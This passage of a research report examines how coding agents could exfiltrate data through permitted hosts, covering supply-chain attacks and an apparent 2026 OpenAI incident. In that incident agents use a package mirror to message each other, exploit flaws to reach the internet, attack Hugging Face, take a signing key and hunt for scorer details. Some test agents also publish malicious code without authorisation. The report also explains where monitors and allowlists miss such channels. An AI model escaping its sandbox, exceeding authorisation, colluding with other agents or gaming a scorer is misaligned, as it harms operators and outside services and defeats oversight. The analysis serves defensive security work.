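The biggest change since these studies is encryption. Paxson and colleagues needed to read the names in DNS lookups, but programs can now send lookups inside an encrypted web connection. Traditional monitoring tools can then no longer read the queries, according to *UFU-Do53-EXF and UFU-DoH-EXF* (2026), which presents datasets for detecting DNS exfiltration. Detectors have to rely on the connection's duration, the number and size of its packets, and the time between them.

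Those features can support a statistical guess, but they can't replace the compression bound. Well-encrypted data looks random and doesn't compress, so the only safe ceiling is roughly the number of bytes sent plus whatever could be encoded in their timing. A 4-kilobyte daily limit would be useless for an agent, since a single request to its model provider can easily exceed that. The compression method still works if the operator forces all DNS lookups through its own resolver, which can read them.

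Web requests have the same problem. Borders conceded that the method can't measure fully encrypted traffic and suggested sending it through a gateway that decrypts it, as some sandbox proxies now do.

Recent research on agents' encrypted traffic is mostly about what an observer can learn about the agent. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents' multi-step work leaves recognisable patterns in the volume and timing of their traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that a system called AgentPrint could identify which agent had produced recorded traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of answers that are right, and 1 is perfect.) However, an operator already knows which coding agent it is running and wants to know what the agent sent.

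Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, came closer to that question. They recorded 3,114 agent runs, some on ordinary tasks and some on hacking tasks, and tested whether 13 existing traffic classifiers could tell them apart without reading the content. All 13 were more than 90 percent accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would also have scored 90 percent, because the test set contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of the better classifiers caught 17 of the 20 and raised two false alarms.

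These rates are rough because there were only 20 malicious runs. The malicious tasks also involved writing attack code and breaking into a practice website, not sending private data out. Exfiltration might be easier to recognise than these tasks if it caused a large and unusual upload. It might be harder to recognise if it looked like a normal push, since Li and colleagues found that the detectors struggled most when malicious work resembled ordinary work.

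In the dataset's two categories where writing code was the most common step, runs transferred an average of about 65 megabytes in one and 47 in the other, counting both directions. The recordings don't establish an upper limit on how much of that traffic could have been hidden data.

An operator could also monitor the agent's tool calls, such as shell commands, which are readable before encryption. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) proposes a detector for these calls and describes them as largely unmonitored by learned detection systems. Such a detector looks for suspicious behaviour but doesn't limit traffic volume.

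### Why the bounds say little about a code host

Even if an operator could decrypt everything, these methods would help much more with some permitted services than with others. They work when legitimate traffic contains little new information, because hidden data then has to show up in the small part of the traffic that the operator can't predict. DNS lookups meet this condition fairly well. Downloads from a package registry should too when the project already lists the packages and versions it needs, because the operator can predict most of the requests.

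A push to a code host doesn't meet the condition, because its purpose is to send new information. Suppose an agent pushes 100 kilobytes of new code, which compresses to 25 kilobytes. The ceiling on hidden data is then 25 kilobytes, enough for about 780 encryption keys. The figure is correct, but it includes both the work the operator asked for and anything the operator didn't want. To separate the two by subtraction, the operator would need to know in advance what code the agent should write.

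Requests to the model provider have a similar problem. The operator could subtract the earlier conversation that each request repeats, but not the files the agent has just read. Private code is supposed to go to the provider, so its presence in a request doesn't show that the agent is exfiltrating it.

The analysts' shortcuts don't work on a code host either. In the DNS study, an analyst could dismiss an alert about google.com because a thief could receive that data only by controlling Google's name servers, which would be a far bigger problem. On a code host, the receiver needs only an account, or just a web browser if the agent posts in public. An analyst who cleared github.com once and never checked it again would stop watching the destination most useful to a thief. Borders and Prakash noted in 2008 that host filters have this weakness, because an attacker could post secrets on any permitted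 site that shows users' input to others, such as Wikipedia.

None of these studies measured commit metadata. Borders's approach would probably suit some of it. An operator who knows which account the agent uses can predict the author field, and the date to within a short interval. The commit message is free text, so most of it would count as new information, like the body of an email.

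## Supply-chain attacks that used code hosts and registries to carry stolen data

Criminals have already moved stolen data through the services that operators let coding agents reach. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into a package, and the code runs on the machines of people who install it. Several such attacks since August 2025 collected access keys from developers' computers and automated build machines, then posted them in public GitHub repositories. These attacks show what happened when programs with ordinary credentials tried to upload stolen data to a code host, although none was designed to test a domain allowlist.

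### How MITRE ATT&CK classifies the technique

The non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Since March 2020, the catalogue has listed "Exfiltration to Code Repository" (T1567.001) as a kind of exfiltration over a web service. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) explains that popular services appeal to attackers because machines on the victim's network probably contact them already, firewall rules may permit the traffic, and encryption further protects the attacker.

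For exfiltration to code repositories, MITRE lists only one countermeasure, a web proxy that blocks unauthorised services. This is sensible for an accounts department that never uses GitHub, but it doesn't help when the code host is authorised, as it is for most coding agents.

Defenders who can't block the host have to look for unusual behaviour. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration to Code Repository* (2025) suggests several warning signs, but a coding agent would trigger some of them during honest work and could avoid others by accident:

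| Warning sign | Coding agent's normal work |
|---|---|
| Upload to a code host soon after large file reads | The agent reads much of a project before it pushes |
| Pushes outside working hours | The agent may work all night |
| Contact with a code host from an unlikely program, such as a spreadsheet | The agent uses developer tools that contact it routinely |
| Unusually large upload | Pushes vary in size, and a stolen key is tiny |

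MITRE lets defenders set the thresholds. An operator who runs one agent on one project could probably set tighter limits than a company with thousands of staff, particularly for upload size.

### The Nx compromise of August 2025

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week. They had stolen the token the project used to publish its packages. As Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the project's account of the attack, the packages searched users' machines for sensitive data and uploaded it to public GitHub repositories.

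These repositories were in the victims' own GitHub accounts, so the uploads went from a developer's machine to GitHub with that developer's credentials, as a normal push does. A domain allowlist that included GitHub would have let the uploads through.

Wiz, a cloud security company, reports in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. GitGuardian (2025), which scans public code for leaked credentials, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half still worked when it checked. The most common secrets were keys for GitHub, npm, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI.

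The Nx maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* reproduces, contains a detailed timeline. The times here count from the first malicious release:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 58 minutes | A user posts a public warning on the project's GitHub page |
| 3 hours 22 minutes | A user reports the problem to npm |
| 3 hours 26 minutes | A member of the Nx team sees the warning |
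| 4 hours 12 minutes | npm removes most of the malicious packages |
| 10 hours 33 minutes | GitHub starts to hide the repositories of stolen data |
| 11 hours 48 minutes | npm removes the last two affected packages |

Outsiders noticed the attack first, but no one read their warning for almost an hour and a half. The stolen data stayed public much longer than the packages did. GitGuardian thought it very likely that the attackers had copied everything before the takedown.

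Removing the repositories also left the stolen credentials usable. Wiz found that almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took the repositories down. The share fell to about 5 percent only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk, around 30 August. GitHub has since extended a service that lets people revoke leaked GitHub credentials, wherever they find them.

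The attackers used the delay to start making victims' private repositories public with leaked tokens on 28 August. StepSecurity credits Brian Kohan and Adnan Khan with alerting the community that day. Wiz counted more than 6,700 exposed repositories from at least 480 accounts. GitGuardian counted 10,767 exposed repositories and found 11,168 working secrets in them, about ten times as many as in the first batch.

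The contents of those private repositories were already on GitHub's servers and didn't have to cross the victims' networks again, so no proxy or traffic limit there could have stopped the exposure. It depended on whether the stolen token had permission to change a repository's visibility. This is another reason for a coding agent's operator to issue a key that can do only what the job needs.

AI agents had a small part in the attack. The malware tried to make AI coding assistants on victims' machines find and list valuable files, then uploaded those files itself. GitGuardian reports that the assistants produced the list on 95 of 366 targeted systems, and that some explicitly refused. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files that the malware collected this way. These results are a poor guide to what current agents would do, because some of the failures came from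 missing credits or permissions rather than refusals, and the models date from the summer of 2025.

AI agents may also have installed the packages, since the maintainers list them among the less obvious ways the packages could have reached a machine. Even an agent that never misbehaves can install a data-stealing package in its sandbox, and the package then has access to the same permitted hosts as the agent.

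### The Shai-Hulud worm and its second wave

The next large attack was Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025. It used publishing tokens stolen from one victim to infect that victim's packages, which then infected other people. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company, which runs npm, was notified of the attack on 14 September. It removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that matched the worm. Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) dates the discovery to 15 September and gives an early count of about 150 packages. GitHub's account gives no total for stolen secrets.

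MITRE's *Shai-Hulud* (2026) places the worm under exfiltration to code repositories because it stored stolen secrets in a new repository in the victim's account. The entry also lists a second destination, a public website that collects any messages sent to it. Few allowlists for coding agents would include that website, but Datadog Security Labs reports that the attackers sent repository secrets there through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. These jobs run on GitHub's machines by default, so their traffic wouldn't pass through a filter on the victim's network. The attackers also made private repositories public, as they had in the Nx case.

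A second wave began on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. The worm again posted the stolen data in public GitHub repositories. A day later, Datadog had linked the data to more than 500 GitHub users and 150 organisations, figures it described as lower bounds. Wiz eventually collected more than 30,000 of the repositories (*Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, 2025). New ones were still appearing more than six days after the attack began, although npm had removed most of the infected packages much earlier.

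The number of stolen secrets depends heavily on what counts as a secret. A GitGuardian analysis republished by Security Boulevard (2025) covers a snapshot of 20,649 repositories from 24 November. The worm's files listed 339,000 distinct secrets, but many were false alarms, a lot of them caused by one of the worm's components. After filtering and a further scan, GitGuardian counted 33,185. Wiz started with up to 400,000 and could verify about 2.5 percent, or roughly 10,000. More than half of those were short-lived tokens, of which only 25 still worked on 1 December. Longer-lived keys were the bigger problem, since over 60 percent of the leaked npm tokens remained valid.

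Most infections in the second wave seem to have happened on automated machines. Wiz estimated that only 23 percent were on developers' computers, and most of the rest were on build systems, typically in Linux containers. A build system resembles a coding agent's sandbox more than a laptop does, because it installs packages and uses access keys with nobody watching.

Second, a missing GitHub login no longer prevented the theft. In the Nx attack, machines without a working login didn't upload anything to GitHub, but in the second wave, data from some machines without one appeared under the accounts of earlier victims, so companies couldn't rule out a leak by checking their own accounts. Keeping GitHub credentials out of a sandbox removes the easiest way to post to GitHub, but a program that obtains somebody else's credentials can still use the permitted connection.

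Wiz credits Aikido, another security company, with being the first to publicise the second wave widely. Individual victims noticed at different speeds. Chehab, in *Root Cause Analysis*, describes what happened at Postman, which makes tools for testing software interfaces:

1. At 9 pm Pacific time on 23 November, an automated build installed an infected package. Within about fifteen minutes, the worm had used a token on the build system to publish three infected versions of each of 17 Postman packages.
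2. Just after midnight, staff reported unusual publishing activity. The company revoked the token 27 minutes later.
3. By 2:11 am, Postman had identified the infected packages. It removed 13 of them but couldn't remove the other four under npm's rules, because other software depended on them.
4. npm removed those four at 7:56 am.

Chehab gives the total exposure as about six hours, but these times imply nearly eleven for the last four packages.

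### Campaigns in 2026

Discovery was faster in at least one later case. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development tools, in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that an outside researcher noticed within 20 to 26 minutes and that npm removed the packages that evening. Establishing the damage took much longer at Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes an internal investigation that ended on 27 May, 16 days after the malicious release, and found that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment.

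Another variant of Shai-Hulud, called ChainDrop, appeared in August. Two early reports published on the same day differed more than threefold on the number of packages affected: Muncaster's (2026) *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

The wfx-loot campaign began on 10 November 2026, and Zorz (2026) reported Aikido's findings about it two days later in *Check your GitHub repos*. The attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to open test requests in 61,764 repositories, including 10,431 in repositories that the accounts didn't own. The malware ran in more than 1,800 repositories, where it sent out GitHub Actions secrets and cloud credentials.

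This time the data went directly to two servers that the attacker controlled. An allowlist on the build machines would probably have blocked those connections. GitHub is testing a firewall for Actions that logs outbound traffic, partly so customers can notice credentials going to a new domain. Such a log would help against wfx-loot but less against the Nx attack, which sent the stolen data to GitHub itself.

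The attacker undid each change within a minute and deleted the job's record and logs. Often the only trace was a missing number in the repository's job history. Zorz warns that finding no known traces proves little, and that the malware may also have run in private repositories, which outside researchers can't see.

The Nx attackers may have used GitHub to protect themselves rather than to get past an allowlist. Wiz suggests that they chose it because they didn't have to acquire a server that investigators could trace. By contrast, wfx-loot succeeded with its own servers, so at least some build machines evidently allow connections to hosts that no developer needs. The campaigns therefore show that trusted services can carry stolen data, but not how often attackers switch to them when a filter blocks everything else.

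### What the registries carried

In the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks, npm delivered the malicious code to victims, and GitHub received the data stolen from them. The evidence that a registry such as npm can carry stolen data out is less direct.

Postman's build system published 51 infected package versions in about fifteen minutes because it could reach npm and held a publishing token. Without the token, it could have downloaded packages over the same connection but not released them under Postman's name. Each publication was an upload to a permitted host, and a package can contain almost any file. An AI model under test has since published a package to PyPI.

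GitHub scans every package version on npm for malware, and a person reviews each detection before the company acts. npm receives more than 30,000 packages each day, hundreds of them malicious. GitHub points out that even a 1 percent rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day, so it can't block everything that looks suspicious. Malware scans might miss a package that contained only somebody's private source code, because there might be no malicious code to find.

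### From loud campaigns to a patient agent

In these attacks, GitHub accepted tens of thousands of uploads from programs with valid credentials. It later removed many of the repositories but couldn't take back what others had copied. This is fairly strong evidence that a misaligned coding agent with similar credentials could exfiltrate data the same way, without unusual skill.

These attacks are weaker evidence about whether anyone would notice an agent stealing data. Criminals attacked thousands of people at once and needed to act before npm removed their packages or victims changed their keys. Security companies examine new releases of popular packages, so many people could discover an infected one. The attackers also gave their repositories matching names or descriptions, so anyone who found one could easily find the rest. An agent that posted a few files once, from one sandbox, would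 create none of these signals.

Many victims didn't notice even the conspicuous attacks. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations whose data had leaked in the Nx attack, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it. The data was public, but often in employees' personal GitHub accounts, which company logs didn't cover. Most of the people who discovered the attacks monitor public packages and repositories, as a job or out of interest, and had no reason to look for any particular company's secrets.

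An agent's operator has some advantages over those companies, because the operator knows which account the agent uses and can record its commands. A new public repository would be easy to spot if the agent created it in that account and someone checked the account's activity log. A post carrying stolen data would be harder to spot among many legitimate ones, particularly on a project where the agent comments in public every day.

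The biggest gap is selection bias, because the public record contains only attacks that someone discovered. If there were 100 campaigns, of which 50 were conspicuous and discovered within hours and the other 50 were never discovered, the record would show 50 campaigns, all discovered within hours. It would look the same if the other 50 had never happened. We therefore can't use a short average time to discovery to estimate how many thefts remain undiscovered.

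Even counts of discovered attacks are incomplete. Researchers often rely on GH Archive, a public copy of GitHub's event feed, to find repositories that GitHub has deleted, but Wiz warns that the archive misses up to half of the events under some conditions.

The quiet stages of the known attacks partly show what is missing from the record. The second Shai-Hulud wave hit PostHog, a software company. ilert dates the attacker's first access to 18 November, when someone opened and quickly closed a proposed change to PostHog's code. The malicious packages did not appear until 24 November. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), published after that wave, warns that attackers can hoard stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later.

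In the Nx attack, the public repositories and malicious packages drew a warning in about two hours. The theft that made the rest of the attack possible had happened two days earlier, when the attackers sent the project's publishing token to an outside website and then deleted traces of the job that sent it. The team learned of the suspicious change behind that theft almost three days after the change was made, while investigating the damage from the malicious packages. An allowlist might have stopped the transfer, since the website wasn't a developer service, but the token was short enough to fit in one comment on any permitted code host.

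## The OpenAI package-registry incident of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training runs and tests used a package server to exchange messages and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended. In July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, without any outsider directing them. Many of the agents could contact almost nothing except the package server, so the incident is the closest published case to a coding agent getting data past a short list of permitted hosts.

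Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole period. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

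The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they saw date from 7 July or later. The account of events in May and June, and the explanation of why nobody stopped the agents sooner, therefore rely on OpenAI's own statements, although the company had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its key findings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions.

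For the week from 7 July, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate contain a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Nobody could read that much in six days, so most of the reading was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues caught several of the model's mistakes, expect that others remain, and can't rule out that it misled them on purpose, so their counts are best treated as estimates.

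### One package server for many agents

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, with tools such as a shell, Python and a package installer. The network rules depended on the task. Some agents could fetch web pages through a centrally controlled cache. Others had no internet access and installed packages from a registry mirror, an internal server that downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies. The mirror ran JFrog's Artifactory software on OpenAI's own infrastructure. In the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack, the agents were supposed to have network access only to install packages through this server, according to OpenAI (2026). This restriction is far stricter than the published allowlists with dozens or hundreds of hosts.

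A mirror is a sensible precaution, since an agent that can't contact PyPI can't publish anything there. But agents that were meant to work alone all shared this mirror, and until July many of them also shared the same credentials for it, which let them leave each other messages. The mirror also needed internet access to download packages, so any flaw in it was useful to an agent that wanted to get out.

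### Notes left with issued credentials

The earliest known file that an agent stored on the mirror dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution, tried and failed to make the mirror fetch outside material, and left a file there in the process.

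On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the mirror asking for it. This is the first known message. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and began to add requests and replies. Over time, the notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board.

The agents used credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, and the mirror accepted what they stored, so they did not need to exploit a vulnerability. This was an overt channel in Kemmerer's terms, and a filter that checked only the host would have let every message through.

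The notes also bear on whether a misaligned agent would have anyone to receive its data. The agent that wrote the first note had arranged nothing in advance. It left the note where other agents might look, and they did, because they had similar problems and the same few tools. In July, Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. They suggest that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, already share much of the context. This is an impression from transcripts, not a controlled test, but it fits the idea that copies of a model could share a code without agreeing on one.

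Training probably strengthened the agents' habit of communicating through improvised channels. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally learned to use such channels during training, even without the official collaboration tool, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. In one run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

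### Flaws that gave agents the internet

Agents also gained internet access through the mirror, a separate failure that required exploiting vulnerabilities. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw to make the mirror send requests to outside addresses for them. They relied partly on information from the message board, which had worked without any flaw. On 26 June, agents used another flaw to gain administrator rights over the mirror, and they later ran their own commands on it.

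| | Messages between agents | Internet access through the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a software flaw | No | Yes |
| What made it possible | Agents shared a server and could store things on it | The server had internet access, and flaws let agents direct it |
| First known success | 12 May | 26 May |
| First known success after the mirror was rebuilt on 6 July | 8 July | 8 July |
| Effect of fixing the flaws | None | Stops it until agents find another flaw |

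According to Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, the release notes for one version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. An operator who installs all eight fixes could still have a server where agents can leave each other messages.

OpenAI's ordinary network controls stopped at least one direct attempt to connect to the internet, made on 9 July by an agent that had broken out of its container. The agent then went through the mirror. If an agent can control what a permitted server requests, the allowlist in effect includes everything that server can reach.

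Some agents reached outside services without the mirror. Also on 26 May, agents with access to the web cache found six publicly exposed Hugging Face access tokens. They used these tokens to create a repository, and one of their requests that day is the earliest confirmed case of these agents writing a file to an outside platform. They also set up a small program on Hugging Face that relayed requests to other sites. OpenAI mentions no flaw in the web cache here and has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July attack. Of the events in this incident, this episode most resembles the situation of an agent behind a domain allowlist, because the agents had a controlled path to a popular service and found somebody else's credentials for it.

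### The rebuilt mirror and the attack on Hugging Face

By 4 July, the agents were using the mirror so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline the next day and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July. The new version blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and new workloads no longer received the shared credentials. The rebuild also erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

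Both failures had recurred by the end of 8 July. Just after midnight UTC that day, about 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online, an agent reached an outside website through it. By 17:00, agents were exchanging messages again, and around 23:00 one of them started what became the main board. Removing the shared credentials hadn't stopped the messages because, as Wijk and colleagues explain, agents could post with only the permissions needed to install packages.

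Even before any agent posted a message, agents could see which packages others were installing, because the mirror didn't keep its users' activity separate. That visibility is enough to create a storage channel, which remains open even if an operator forbids agents to upload files, as long as agents share a cache and can see what is in it.

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them joined in. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack.

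On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens with write access and shared them on the board. The next day, agents combined exposed credentials with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, first to read private files and then to run commands on its servers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Activity dropped early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

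### What data moved, and in which direction

Most of the messages went from one agent to another, with no outsider reading them. The board let data leak between sandboxes, so an agent could have used it to pass private code to other agents. To get the code outside OpenAI, the agent would also have needed internet access, or another agent on the same mirror that had access and would forward the code.

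Some data did reach outside services, and some came in:

| Data | Where it went | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rows from a private dataset on Hugging Face | A public dataset on Hugging Face | A "small subset" |
| Private archive from a cybersecurity benchmark | A public dataset on Hugging Face | 16 megabytes |
| Private file from the same benchmark | Into OpenAI's environment, through the mirror | 731 megabytes |
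| Key for signing the mirror's administrator credentials | An outside site | One key |

The first row is the clearest example of private data becoming public. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential from one of Hugging Face's machines to take the data rows, then copied them into the public dataset. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as private evaluation data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had earlier reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models or datasets.

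The 731-megabyte file shows that a mirror under an agent's control can move data much faster than the slow channels of covert-channel theory. At the Orange Book's limit of one bit per second, sending the file would take about 185 years. However, the file was coming in, and the agents mostly wanted information that might help with their tests, so the incident doesn't show how much of an operator's private data they would have sent out if that had been their goal.

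The signing key is the clearest case of exfiltration of one of OpenAI's own secrets. It is much smaller than anything else in the table, but anyone holding it could have forged administrator credentials for the mirror. A traffic-volume limit loose enough to allow package installs would almost certainly have missed it.

The agents also stored data in some of the same kinds of places as the criminals behind the supply-chain attacks. The agents used public Hugging Face datasets and an exposed account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. They controlled the Hugging Face machines they had broken into by passing commands and results through a public Hugging Face dataset instead of connecting directly. A connection from one of those machines to Hugging Face's own site would presumably look routine. In its July statement, OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that agents had used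 during the attack, one as a relay and staging point and one for storage.

### Test scores, reduced safeguards and knowing misbehaviour

The agents on the main board were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym. In each task, a model must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks are 22 percent of the total but made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

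OpenAI initially explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many agents had both motives, and the investigators didn't check these classifications in detail.

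These agents count as misaligned if they knew that OpenAI didn't want the attack, and many did. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. A few agents declined to take part. Others noted that the attack was outside their task but carried on, sometimes because other agents were doing it too. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

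Some of the agents also behaved a little like hijacked agents, picking up goals and instructions from the board, even though no outsider had planted any text. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent held back because it thought its next step was unauthorised, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. So bad behaviour can spread between agents through a shared server even if no private data passes through it.

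The test conditions make it a poor guide to how often a coding agent in ordinary use would act this way. OpenAI was measuring its models' maximum capabilities, so it had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had also left out the instructions and review systems used in its products, and its later tests found such behaviour far rarer with some of these in place. Some agents had much larger reasoning budgets than customers can buy, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

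The exact instructions might matter too. Wijk and colleagues report that they told agents to use only the intended vulnerability. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt, which makes it harder to judge how much the wording contributed.

These limits apply much more to how likely the behaviour is than to what the mirror allowed. The mirror accepted messages from agents trying to get test scores, and would have accepted the same messages from agents trying to pass on private source code. Leaving a note required neither the unusual skill nor the large amount of computing needed to find and exploit unknown flaws.

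### Missed warnings and detection on 19 July

Staff or monitoring tools at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the alert that finally led them to stop the tests:

| Date | What they noticed | What happened next | Time until 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the board | Nearly 8 weeks |
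| 27 June | A tool detected a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run needn't stop | 22 days |
| 5 July | An alert about the failed mirror led responders to signs of administrator-level control | OpenAI rebuilt the mirror and resumed tests two days later | 14 days |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to understand with hindsight. The responders had worked out that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, which was most of what they needed to know. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for the response still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. The fixes dealt mainly with a security hole in the mirror, but the agents still tended to look for such holes and for each other. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could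 have triggered an earlier response", but changes "could" to "should" in its shorter summary.

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests associated with the mirror. This was 68 days after the first note and almost eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The alert was triggered by agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential storage and took control of a machine that hosted the mirror.

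Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model, in a separate test. They regained administrator rights using key material that earlier agents had left on the mirror. A message left by one agent can therefore reach a later run of another model, so keeping a shared server's contents between runs is risky.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's mirror in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the following day.

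The three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, were triggered by a network scan, an overloaded server and odd identity requests. None was triggered by messages between agents or by data exfiltration. An agent that only left notes, using the credentials it was given, would probably have triggered none of them. The only early warning that came from the board itself was the team's observation in late May.

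OpenAI ran the mirror and could read everything on it. On 20 July, OpenAI copied the part of the mirror that held the main board. That part contained about 20 million entries, of which around 1.2 million carried messages or pieces of files. Wijk and colleagues estimate from an initial inspection that less than 5 percent of the rest looked like ordinary package use. A simple daily check of what agents were storing would probably have exposed the board long before it reached that size.

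OpenAI has since removed the mirror from this environment, and it now puts much of its effort into monitoring the reasoning that models write as they work. It already monitored many training runs and most internal coding agents this way, but not the tests in this incident. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this estimate already knowing what had happened, and an agent that wrote less about its plans would be harder to catch.

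## Packages and pull requests sent out by agents under test

The agents in the OpenAI incident left most of their messages on a server inside the company. In three other cases made public in July and August 2026, agents wrote directly to PyPI or GitHub without permission. All three happened during tests:

| Case | Network access | What the agent sent out | Who noticed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
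| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 publishes a package on PyPI | Open by mistake | Malicious code | PyPI removed the package within about an hour; Anthropic found the run on 24 July |
| Agents tested by a UK government institute target a project on GitHub | Open on purpose | Malicious code, messages and files | Outsiders objected during the run; the institute noticed on 28 July, three days after the activity began |
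| An OpenAI model posts a research result on GitHub | Sandbox meant to block outside access | A new training method | OpenAI closed the post "quickly", but gives no time |

Of the three cases, only OpenAI's had restrictions in force, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they included a domain allowlist. The other two show that agents will use these services without authorization when they can reach them, but neither tests whether a filter would stop them.

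### A malicious package on PyPI

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but after a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, they did have access. As is common in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

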